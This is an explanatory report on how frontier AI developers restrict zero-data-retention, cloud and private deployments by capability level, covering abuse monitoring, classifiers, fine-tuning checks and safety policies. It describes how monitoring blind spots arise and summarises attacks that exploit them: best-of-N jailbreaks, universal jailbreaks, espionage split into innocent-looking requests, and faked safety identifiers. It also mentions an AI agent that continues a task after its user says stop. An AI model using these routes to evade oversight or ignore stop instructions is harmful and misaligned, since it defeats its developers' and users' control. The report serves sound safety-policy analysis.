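# Restricting zero-data-retention and private deployments of frontier AI models by capability level

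## What a developer can see in each kind of deployment

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and the companies that develop them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to them in several ways. Ordinarily, a business customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, and the developer keeps a copy for some weeks in case it has to investigate misuse. Some customers cannot accept that copy. A hospital may have promised its patients that no outside company will hold their records, and a defence ministry may not let the text leave the building. Such customers can sign a contract under which the developer stores nothing, use a service in which a cloud company runs the model, or run the model themselves. All of these options reduce what the developer can learn about how people use its model. That mattered less when the models could do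 little harm, but as they improved at tasks such as finding software flaws, developers had to ask whether to offer the same options for every model.

### One request, from customer to model and back

Suppose a software firm has built an assistant on OpenAI's API (application programming interface, the channel through which the firm's program calls the model). When a user types a question, the firm's program sends it to OpenAI with its own instructions and the earlier messages. It may also attach a safety identifier, a fixed code for that user. OpenAI suggests making the code from a scrambled email address or account number, so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning who they are. The firm can log all of this before sending it, whatever OpenAI does later.

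The developer's servers first check whether the customer's settings allow the request. Anthropic offers some models only to customers who permit storage, according to its *API and data retention*, and returns an error to anyone else. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material as they arrive. Request-level safeguards then score a single request and its answer at the moment of use, without needing stored data. These checks usually rely on a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk. When a user may be breaking its rules, it can withhold the answer while it runs more checks, and the user receives nothing if the answer fails them.

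After the model answers, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours on the machine that computed them. This saves work when the next message begins with the same text.

By default, OpenAI keeps a log for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs it to protect its services or other people from harm. The log may contain the prompt, the response and the classifier's results. Some features, such as file uploads and resumable conversations, store another copy because they could not work otherwise.

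The provider keeps the log for abuse monitoring, in which software or staff check customer traffic for harmful use. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, says that classifiers first label harmful text and grade its severity. A second system scores each customer's pattern of use, with weight given to how often harmful content appears and to signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (efforts to get a model to drop its restrictions). Another AI model then re-examines a sample of the flagged material, and Microsoft employees read the cases it cannot settle with enough confidence. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and usually allows a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending the account. OpenAI has a similar procedure for GPT-5. It warns the organisation, then ends its access if the harmful requests continue past a set period,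 usually seven days.

Part of this work is cross-request monitoring, which means analyzing many stored requests together, across sessions or accounts, to find patterns that are not visible in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two examples. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works. Espionage and data-extortion campaigns spread over many requests, and their purpose may become clear only when someone examines those requests together. OpenAI adds a danger that involves no bad actor, in which an AI agent working on a long task continues after its user has told it to stop.

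Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, the provider discards prompts and outputs once it has processed a request, with stated exceptions. This removes the records it would need for most monitoring.

### Five arrangements compared

Besides storage, deployments differ in who operates the classifier, who can cut off a user, and whether the developer can still change the model after release. This last difference matters because a developer that discovers a new jailbreak will want to fix the model everywhere it is deployed.

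| Arrangement | Who runs the classifier | Who holds the logs | Who can suspend a user | Can the developer update or withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard API with 30-day storage | The developer | The developer | The developer | Yes, directly |
| ZDR API | The developer | The customer, if it keeps any; the developer has at most classifier results, apart from the exceptions | The developer | Yes, directly |
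| Cloud partner's service | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company | Only through the cloud company |
| Weights on the customer's own or an air-gapped system | The customer, if anyone | The customer, if anyone | The customer | Only if the customer installs the new version or deletes the old one |
| Fine-tuned model on the developer's API | The developer, which also tests the finished model | The developer, including the training files | The developer | Yes, by retiring the base model |

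In the two API rows, OpenAI can block a single end user if the customer sends safety identifiers. Without them, it may have to cut off the whole organisation.

The cloud row covers services that sell other companies' models, such as Microsoft's Foundry and Bedrock, which is run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own data centres, without any connection to OpenAI's services, and does not make prompts or answers available to OpenAI. On Bedrock, the models run in accounts that belong to Amazon's staff and that the models' developers cannot access. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that when AWS stores traffic to detect abuse, it keeps and reviews the data itself and does not share prompts or answers with the developer. An earlier version of the document allowed AWS to share classifier statistics with developers, but never content. The newer version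 does not mention sharing these statistics.

The developer sees almost nothing on these services, but it keeps some influence because it can set conditions. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers require Amazon to carry out human review before a customer may use their models. The developer then relies on the cloud company's review, whose quality is hard to judge from outside because the cloud company, unlike the developer, has no special knowledge of how people misuse that model elsewhere.

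The cloud company that sells access to a model does not always handle the customer's data. Amazon processes customer data on Bedrock, but Anthropic processes it on Claude Platform on AWS, so a firm that says it uses Claude "on AWS" could be sending its text to either company. Google Cloud also offers one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages.

In the fourth row the customer holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the system is also air-gapped, meaning cut off from every outside network, the developer cannot see how the model is used or access it. A contract can oblige the customer to run a classifier, keep logs and report misuse, but the developer would have only the customer's word that it did. Models whose weights anyone may download are the extreme case. AWS keeps flagged traffic for most OpenAI models for up to 30 days, but exempts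 a few models whose weights OpenAI has published. AWS does not give a reason, but a plausible one is that logging would catch only careless people, since anyone else could run the same model themselves.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's own examples, changes the model, so the developer's earlier safety tests may no longer describe it. The developer therefore has to inspect the training data, the fine-tuned model, or both. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many answers in any one category fail. Microsoft also screens the training examples and stops the job if it finds content above a set level of severity. Customers call a model that has passed through the same API as any other. OpenAI excludes fine-tuning jobs from ZDR and keeps the training files until the customer deletes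 them, so on its own service it can see more of a fine-tuning customer than of a ZDR customer. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, and since May 2026 it has not let organisations start fine-tuning if they had never done so before.

### What zero data retention leaves in place

Request-level safeguards still run for ZDR customers, because they act before there is any data to discard. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes extra measures for ZDR customers who use the company's models with strong hacking skills. Under these measures, a suspicious request can end in an error, sometimes after part of the answer has already appeared. This makes sense if the developer cannot review a doubtful case later and has to decide immediately.

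Developers can still keep some information under zero-data-retention (ZDR) contracts. Anthropic keeps its classifier's results, though not the text, and uses them to enforce its rules. OpenAI can limit a ZDR customer's access when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. Counting classifier results is a crude way to monitor activity across requests, but it may be enough against some attacks. For example, suppose a classifier has a 99% chance of stopping each harmful variant in a best-of-N jailbreaking attack, independently of the others. An attacker who sends 300 variants then has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The true figure is probably lower because real variants resemble one another. But the attack would also produce nearly 300 flags, which a developer would notice even if it stored nothing else.

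ZDR makes it harder to detect an espionage campaign that someone has split into ordinary-looking programming questions. The classifier passes each question, so there are no flags to count, and the text is gone by the time anyone suspects something. ZDR therefore mostly weakens a developer's ability to detect misuse that looks innocent piece by piece and to review the classifier's mistakes. Microsoft warns that detection may also be less accurate under its own version, modified abuse monitoring, which turns off storage and human review for approved customers while automated checks may continue. It does not say how much less accurate, which makes it difficult to weigh the loss against the privacy that customers gain.

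The promise to discard data also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scan flags as apparent child sexual abuse material so that employees can examine them, regardless of the contract's other terms. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that the law requires the company to report such material. Anthropic's exception is broader. If its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years, even for a ZDR customer, and it may keep data wherever the law requires. OpenAI can also make particular models ineligible for ZDR for an individual customer, after written notice, where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

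Some product features are also exceptions to ZDR. Anthropic's batch service, which processes large jobs in the background, stores data for 29 days, and its tool for running code may store data for up to 30. When a ZDR customer uses these features, the arrangement doesn't cover that data, and in most cases the customer gets no error message about it. Data that a customer sends to an outside tool is subject to that tool's rules.

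### Storage, review and training

Storing data, reading it and training on it are separate acts, and a contract can allow one while forbidding the others. OpenAI stores API data for 30 days by default, but since March 2023 it has not trained on that data unless the customer agrees. Anthropic makes the same commitment about any data it retains. A customer who moves from ZDR to 30-day storage is therefore not handing over training data, which is what people who object to retention often fear. The customer does take on the risk that a thief, a court or an employee obtains the text while it is stored.

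A developer can store conversations without letting staff read them, or review them without storing them. OpenAI offers some customers a form of retention in which it keeps encrypted logs on its own systems but rules out human review unless the law requires it. In Microsoft's automated review, an AI model reads flagged prompts, and the review system stores nothing. For the models that require storage, Anthropic retains conversations, but by default none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for instance after a flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

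Bedrock's settings make the same distinctions, ordered by how much access they allow. Under the most restrictive setting, AWS writes nothing to permanent storage. Under the next, the model's own terms apply, and AWS may keep data to prevent abuse. Under a less restrictive setting, the customer allows AWS employees to read the data it keeps. An old setting, the least restrictive, allowed AWS to share data with the model's developer, which it no longer does. Each model requires a minimum level of access, and a customer whose setting allows less cannot use that model.

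### The question of capability

Any of these arrangements can be reasonable for a model that could not help much with a serious crime. The case for them weakens when a model passes a capability threshold, a level of measured or presumed dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as "High" and GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and applies additional automated checks to models at either level. Even then, a developer may have good reason to let some customers use the model unobserved. A hospital with a ZDR contract creates the same blind spot as an anonymous buyer with a new account, but poses much less danger. Refusing the hospital would lose the developer a useful customer for a small gain in safety.

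By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI differed in their approaches. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's new rule of 30-day data storage for its most capable models with OpenAI's plan to look for patterns of misuse in data that the customer controls. Both companies were addressing the question of at what capability level a developer should withhold options that limit what it can see, and from whom.

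## 2023 to 2025: from exemptions by customer need to the first capability thresholds

When companies began selling large language models through APIs, they granted exemptions from data storage based on the customer, not the model's capabilities. A firm with confidential records had a good case, and the provider might also ask how the firm planned to use the model. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that they thought might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Both companies added safeguards for that reason but continued to offer zero data retention.

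### Exemptions for sensitive data

OpenAI's 30-day storage of API data began in March 2023. The company offered ZDR, subject to approval, only to trusted customers with sensitive applications. These conditions concerned the customer and its work rather than the model.

Microsoft had a similar rule for Azure OpenAI, its service for OpenAI's models. *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (Mackie, 2023) quoted the June 2023 terms, under which Microsoft stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days but stored nothing for customers that had obtained approval to turn off abuse monitoring and had done so. Microsoft later called this option modified abuse monitoring.

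According to a June 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, the exemption was for uses that both involved sensitive, highly confidential or legally regulated data and were unlikely to lead to harmful outputs or misuse. A hospital summarizing its own patient notes would probably qualify. A public chatbot would have more trouble, even if its users' messages were very private, because strangers could type anything into it.

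By November 2024, according to Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, only customers and partners who worked with a Microsoft account team could apply for an exemption. Microsoft also made customers register each intended use and limited them to those uses. These conditions gave Microsoft some knowledge of the firms it exempted, but they left out a small clinic with no account team, even if its records were as sensitive as a large hospital's. By March 2025 Microsoft described the reasons for applying more loosely. A customer might have highly sensitive data, or might simply not want Microsoft to store and read its text. The extra eligibility criteria still applied, and Microsoft used the same wording in July 2025.

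The exemption ended storage and human review, but Microsoft still filtered prompts and answers in real time. The customers who could apply to change abuse monitoring could also apply to change the filters. A customer with both exemptions would have had weaker filters and no stored record of what got through them, although Microsoft placed further restrictions on use under each exemption.

Microsoft's test was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it works less well for more dangerous models because a customer registers only the use it intends. Someone who steals a hospital's API key, the password its programs use to reach the model, can ask the model about anything.

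Customers of Amazon's Bedrock did not need an exemption. When Amazon opened the service to all customers in September 2023, it promised not to store their prompts and answers or pass them to the companies that had developed the models. The promise covered every developer's models, including Anthropic's Claude, so a customer could keep Anthropic from seeing how it used Claude by buying access through Bedrock.

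### Early arguments for keeping control

Researchers had meanwhile begun to argue that developers should keep some control over a model after releasing it. Toby Shevlane made the case in *Structured Access* (2022), when the debate over dangerous AI research was mostly about whether developers should release their code and weights or keep them secret. Shevlane pointed out that a developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy. He called this structured access and thought it worked best when the model ran in the cloud.

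Structured access requires the developer to restrict what users can do with the model and to stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying the model or working out how it was built. Users who run the model on their own computers can remove a filter or retrain the model, but API users can do neither unless the developer allows it.

Shevlane's argument applies more strongly to private deployment than to data storage, because a ZDR contract passes his test fairly easily, while model weights on a customer's own machines mostly fail it.

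*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, assumed that testing before release would sometimes fail and that a developer might discover only afterwards that its model was dangerous. Drawing on cybersecurity incident response, it described corrections the developer could then make, such as restricting certain users, limiting how often people could call the model, blocking some uses, or withdrawing the model. It advised developers to keep control of access, set up teams to prepare for such incidents, and agree with customers beforehand that corrections are allowed. It acknowledged that most of this is unenforceable once anyone can download the weights.

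Their proposal gives a stronger reason to worry about ZDR, because a developer has to notice a problem before it can correct it. A developer with no stored traffic can still withdraw a model within hours, but it may not learn that it needs to, or may learn only from press reports. However, a developer can find many problems without reading customers' text, for instance by attacking its own model or paying others to do so. How far those methods can replace stored traffic became a practical question in 2025.

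### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under the versions in force in 2025, a model that passed a capability threshold needed a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic noted in May 2025 that all its models had run under ASL-2 until that month. For deployment, ASL-2 required a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection, checks on fine-tuning, and ways for people to report dangerous outputs, but the requirements did not mention keeping logs.

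Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4. A model would reach the ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 met this threshold, but could no longer rule it out because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests.

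The deployment standard required Anthropic to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Several of its seven criteria affect what a developer needs to see.

For monitoring, Anthropic had to state in advance what evidence would show that the system was within the accepted level of risk, and then review the system's performance at regular intervals. Examples included analysis of past traffic and "any necessary retention of logs". The same phrase appears in the criterion on fixing jailbreaks quickly. Neither criterion sets a retention period or explains when logs are necessary, so Anthropic could decide both for itself.

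Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) reproduces a technical plan from October 2024 with four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower classifiers that examine answers afterwards, and procedures for responding to new jailbreaks. In the slower layer, a small, cheap model might scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.

Anthropic deployed a version of this in May 2025. The real-time classifiers were language models that read prompts and answers and blocked a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. Offline monitors examined traffic later, after answers had already gone out. They could not block those answers, but because no user was waiting for them, they could use more computing power and make fewer mistakes. They also let Anthropic estimate how often attacks got past the real-time classifiers and how often the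 classifiers blocked harmless requests.

Some legitimate users, such as researchers who study dangerous pathogens, need answers that the classifiers would block. The standard allowed Anthropic to give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards if it could show that other controls gave equivalent assurance. The controls it suggested included vetting, monitoring and log retention. Anthropic considered organisations it already had a relationship with, and checked that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its rules. It exempted approved users from certain classifier actions, continued to monitor them, and reserved the right to switch the classifiers back on. This is close to the advance agreement on corrections that O'Brien, Ee and Williams had recommended.

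The last criterion covered third-party environments. Anthropic had to document how its models would meet all the other criteria on a partner's systems, where the safeguards might differ. It reported that real-time classifiers and access controls were consistent across environments, and that offline monitoring and rapid response operated everywhere with "some technical implementation differences". These differences could matter a great deal on a service where Anthropic cannot read the traffic. But Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the public version of its argument that it had met the standard, omits the documentation on partners for confidentiality. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the monitoring on Bedrock, for example, was as good as Anthropic's own.

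A footnote in the standard went further on private deployment. Anthropic wrote that a model might be unable to pass the required adversarial tests if the company released its weights or let untrusted users fine-tune it without moderation, because fine-tuning can easily remove safeguards. In effect, this ruled out uncontrolled release of the weights of any model at this level because of its capabilities. Anthropic placed no comparable limit on ZDR.

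### ZDR traffic under ASL-3

Anthropic described its offline monitoring as "subject to retention and privacy constraints". For ZDR customers, these constraints presumably left little or nothing to examine. Anthropic did not say what share of its traffic they affected.

That is an odd fit for the kind of attack that worried Anthropic most. After consulting experts, Anthropic expected an amateur attacker to need substantial guidance from a model, in dozens of queries over weeks or months. Cross-request monitoring seems well suited to finding such a person, whereas a developer without it has to stop the attack by blocking individual answers.

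Anthropic thought it could mostly do so. Its argument centred on universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly every question in a field. Without one, an attacker would have to defeat the classifiers again for each question. Anthropic had tested an earlier set of classifiers, which covered chemical weapons, in a public contest that asked people to extract answers to eight forbidden questions. According to Anthropic, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

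This is good evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but it doesn't show that they were out of reach, since a determined attacker can spend 50 hours looking for one. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifiers it used in production were smaller than those in the contest and aimed to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat. However, the production classifiers stopped 98.3% of attacks in an automated test built from earlier successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for a previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack.

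The second half of the argument was that Anthropic would quickly fix any public jailbreak. In one experiment, it had a language model write many variations on known attacks and trained a classifier on them, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create, but deploying it could take days. It also blocked more harmless biology questions than before. Anthropic expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, so someone who needed help for 60 days would have a working jailbreak on at most 6 to 12 of them.

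This estimate depends on finding out about jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic expected to learn of them through its bug bounty, which paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, through outside firms that watched public forums and black markets, and through its own attacks on the model. None of these requires a customer's text, so ZDR did little to weaken the argument about public jailbreaks, which Anthropic considered the most important threat.

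ZDR matters more when an attacker finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret. Anthropic thought a secret jailbreak was unlikely to help an attacker for long, because the many people hunting for bounties would probably find the same method. That may well be true on average, but in a particular case the offline monitors might be the only safeguard that could catch the attacker in the act, and they cannot do so if the attacker's account has ZDR.

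Monitoring also mattered more for trusted users. Anthropic relied partly on continued monitoring of their traffic to address the risk that someone might impersonate a trusted user or steal a real one's API key. A customer with both a classifier exemption and full ZDR would have been subject to neither of the main technical safeguards. Anthropic would probably have had to rely almost entirely on vetting to show equivalent assurance for such a customer.

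By August 2025 Anthropic was also analysing activity across conversations. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together to find account-level problems. Anthropic used it to look for harmful hacking and influence campaigns. To use this method, a provider must have access to the text for long enough to summarise it. Some other signals, such as a sudden jump in an account's activity, do not depend on the text and could in principle remain available under ZDR.

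All of this assumes that the classifiers were running wherever people used the model, which requires the developer to know every place it runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers were not running on the platforms where contractors rate the answers of Anthropic's models, which the company had overlooked. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk that its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw on the same platforms to obtain an API key, which for about two weeks gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this incident from an outside tip.

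### OpenAI's biology safeguards and the safety identifier

OpenAI reached the corresponding point in its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, two months after Anthropic. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer for the user, as "High" in biology. It applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution, as Anthropic had, although it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

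OpenAI used two automated monitors. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether an answer was too dangerous to show. OpenAI could also suspend or ban the accounts of users who kept seeking dangerous help, even if the monitors had blocked every answer.

Account-level enforcement is fairly simple in ChatGPT, where each user has an account with OpenAI. It is harder on the API, where a single customer's program may send OpenAI questions from thousands of people, all under the customer's name. OpenAI had to deal with this in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 through the API and treated the model's reasoning version as High in biology too.

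OpenAI's answer was the safety identifier, which customers send in the `safety_identifier` field. OpenAI planned to recommend the field to customers whose traffic repeatedly included requests for harmful biological information, rather than require it from everyone, and said it might revoke the access of those who declined.

The code also makes classifier results more informative. Suppose a firm with 10,000 users produces 40 biology flags in a week. If the flags come from 40 people, most are probably students or false alarms, but if they all come from one person, OpenAI has good reason to investigate. It can tell these cases apart by counting flags for each code, without storing any text.

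OpenAI's later rules for hacking describe the procedure more clearly. OpenAI suspends an individual user only after human review and warnings, and customers can appeal before the seven-day restriction ends. Under those rules, OpenAI can also limit individual users of a ZDR customer, in addition to running its extra request-level checks. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI had a comparable rule for ZDR customers in biology in 2025.

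The identifier also has weaknesses. OpenAI depends on the customer to assign the codes honestly, and a malicious customer could invent a new one for every request. Even if the customer is honest, a banned user may be able to get a new code by returning with another email address. The identifier is most useful against careless or persistent individuals using a well-run firm's product. Such cases may be common, but they are not the most dangerous.

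### What version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy kept

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first version, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic also now considered a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and preferred to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about risk.

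Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help amateurs with chemical or biological weapons. Its summary of those protections is shorter than the 2025 standard.

| Subject | The 2025 standard and Anthropic's measures | The summary in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking harmful answers | Real-time classifiers as one of several layers | Keeps them, at least as robust as the first ones |
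| Monitoring | Offline monitors, bug bounty, outside intelligence on jailbreaks, and any necessary logs | Keeps the bug bounty and outside intelligence; does not name offline monitors or logs |
| Trusted users | Reduced safeguards only with equivalent assurance from other controls | Keeps access controls for exempted users; does not repeat the test of equivalence |
| Third-party environments | Documentation that partners' systems meet the same criteria | Does not mention them |

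Customers and critics could no longer cite a line in the policy that required logs where necessary or equal protection on a partner's cloud. Anthropic may have continued to do the things that the summary leaves out. It wrote that its protections "include" the listed measures, and it must describe its safeguards and any noteworthy departure from them in periodic Risk Reports. The policy also has an officer review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with its terms.

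The recommendation for the industry is flexible on the same point. A developer should have restrictions on the model's behaviour "and/or" ways to detect violations and act on them quickly, and a strong case that attackers cannot reliably get round these measures. A developer with excellent classifiers could in theory meet this recommendation without storing any traffic.

Anthropic has since improved its ability to find jailbreaks without customer data. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the safety targets that accompany the new policy, includes an October 2026 report on an automated system for finding them. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system did better than the best human entries to Anthropic's bug bounties in 23 of the 24 combinations and equally well in the other. It took one or two days, whereas the bounties had taken weeks or months.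 The system makes stored traffic less important for discovering weaknesses, but it cannot identify who is exploiting them.

### How far retention depended on capability

By the end of 2025, a model's capability affected which classifiers ran and how strictly a developer enforced its rules, but had little effect on whether the developer kept the customer's text. The best evidence is a goal that Anthropic set in February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3. The company wrote that it offered ZDR to many customers, that offering it to all of them would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse, and that it wanted "better principles for which customers are offered which retention policies". It also wanted to know how ZDR could remain safe as models improved. Anthropic probably would not have set this goal if it already had a rule linking retention to capability.

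There are some signs of an earlier link. The ASL-3 standard mentioned logs and applied only to models above a threshold, so capability had arguably begun to matter on paper. Microsoft may also have begun to consider capability during this period. By June 2026 it warned that some advanced models might have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring. It is unclear when the company added that warning, and the reasons it published in July 2025 still concerned only the customer's data and wishes.

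The developers' approach was defensible while biology was the main concern. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a developer can block nearly all such answers and exempt a small group it has vetted. But an attacker and a security engineer may ask for much the same help with hacking, and a classifier that blocks both will drive away many honest customers. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its roadmap of safety goals that it had already seen sophisticated attempts to use its models for espionage, which is hard to detect under ZDR.

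Anthropic finished its internal study of retention on 29 March 2026. On 5 May it decided against setting a new public goal with a deadline, but announced a major project to change how it retained data for "certain future models".

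## 2023 to 2026: fine-tuning services and what their operators inspect

A provider that offers fine-tuning can learn more, and sooner, by examining the training data and the finished model than by waiting for problems to appear in stored requests and answers. But the training data may be the most confidential text the customer owns.

### From training file to working model

Suppose an insurer wants a model to sort letters into its own claim categories. It creates a file of past letters, each paired with the correct category. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and suggests starting with 50, while Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. OpenAI advises customers to make the examples as realistic as possible, so the insurer will probably use real letters containing names and medical details.

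After the upload, the operator can in principle read the whole file. ZDR does not fit this step well because the service must keep the file until training ends, and OpenAI excludes fine-tuning jobs from ZDR. Google Cloud takes the file from the customer's own cloud storage and lets the customer protect the job with encryption keys that the customer holds, called customer-managed keys. Others can then read the stored data only with the customer's permission. But the training software has to read the unencrypted text, and a screening program could read it then too.

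Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* (2025) describes an automated check of the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the file fails, Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and charges nothing. The evaluations run in a private workspace for each customer, and Microsoft stores no training data for them, only the final verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. This protects the customer but leaves Microsoft little to re-examine if the software made a mistake.

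Customers cannot adjust these checks. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes an organisation's training job that failed after the software flagged 70 items for violence. The organisation was building a classifier and needed the violent examples. Microsoft had already approved it to change the content filters on models it deployed, but that approval did not cover training.

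OpenAI also seems to screen training files, although its fine-tuning guide does not describe how. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected harmless data as an "unsafe training file" without explaining what triggered the block.

During training, the operator mostly sees statistics, such as how closely the model's answers match the examples. These are useful for judging quality but of little use for judging safety. OpenAI saves a usable copy of the model after each of the last three passes through the data, but does not say whether it tests each copy separately.

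Reinforcement fine-tuning is harder to inspect. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Google Cloud accepts up to 16 scoring functions per job, including programs that the customer writes and hosts. An operator that screened only the prompts would not know which answers the customer was rewarding.

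When training ends, the operator can test the model. OpenAI tests it in the 13 categories mentioned earlier, and Microsoft simulates a conversation with it, using the same approach as for its base models. The operator can write the questions itself, so neither test has to expose the customer's data, and testing probably intrudes on the customer's privacy less than the other inspections do.

The insurer then calls the finished model using the model's own name. If a ZDR contract covers those calls, the operator may still have the insurer's training file but will have no record of the conversations. The operator would know that the insurer had trained a model to sort claims letters, but it might not notice an employee using the model to write fraudulent ones.

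### Ordinary training data can weaken refusals

As part of a larger study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model stays safe when an honest customer fine-tunes it on harmless data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and ran their own fine-tuning of a small chat version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and also trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection for models that read images. Each model went through the data once.

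Before and after training, the researchers gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
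| LLaVA-Instruct | Not applicable | 0%, 18.8% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, about 105 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 330 answers received the worst grade, compared with 18 before.

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may lose some of its safety because it forgets part of its safety training as it learns something new, or because training it to be useful works against its training to refuse. The loss was uneven, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories. Higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes generally made the loss worse.

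The researchers also tried adding examples of refusals to the training data. With 250 of them mixed into Alpaca, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 it was 22.1%. A provider could add such examples to every customer's job, which would probably help, but in these experiments they did not bring the rate back to its level before fine-tuning.

These are old models, and the study measured how often they gave prohibited answers, not how much harm the answers could do. Its results therefore don't show whether fine-tuning a 2026 model would help someone make a weapon. But the problem was still present in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models. Later research also found that inspecting training data is not enough to keep a fine-tuned model safe.

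So a provider that reads every training file, at some cost to its customers' privacy, still has to examine the model.

### Which models customers can fine-tune

A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI listed six companies that offered fine-tuning to customers or had announced plans to: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon. By late 2026 customers had fewer options, especially among the strongest models.

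OpenAI lists only the GPT-4.1 family for ordinary fine-tuning, and no GPT-5 or GPT-6 model. The GPT-4.1 version names date from April 2025. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists only o4-mini, from the same month, for that method. OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedules o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model for shutdown on 23 October 2026, which would leave only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini available for fine-tuning.

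OpenAI is also closing the service to existing customers. Since 2 July 2026, only organisations that have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days can start new fine-tuning jobs, and from 6 January 2027 no organisation will be able to start one. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but can act faster for safety reasons.

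AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, whose version name is dated March 2024. Bedrock also sells Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, according to AWS's *Models at a glance*. Customers can fine-tune several of Amazon's Nova models and versions of Meta's Llama with up to 90 billion parameters.

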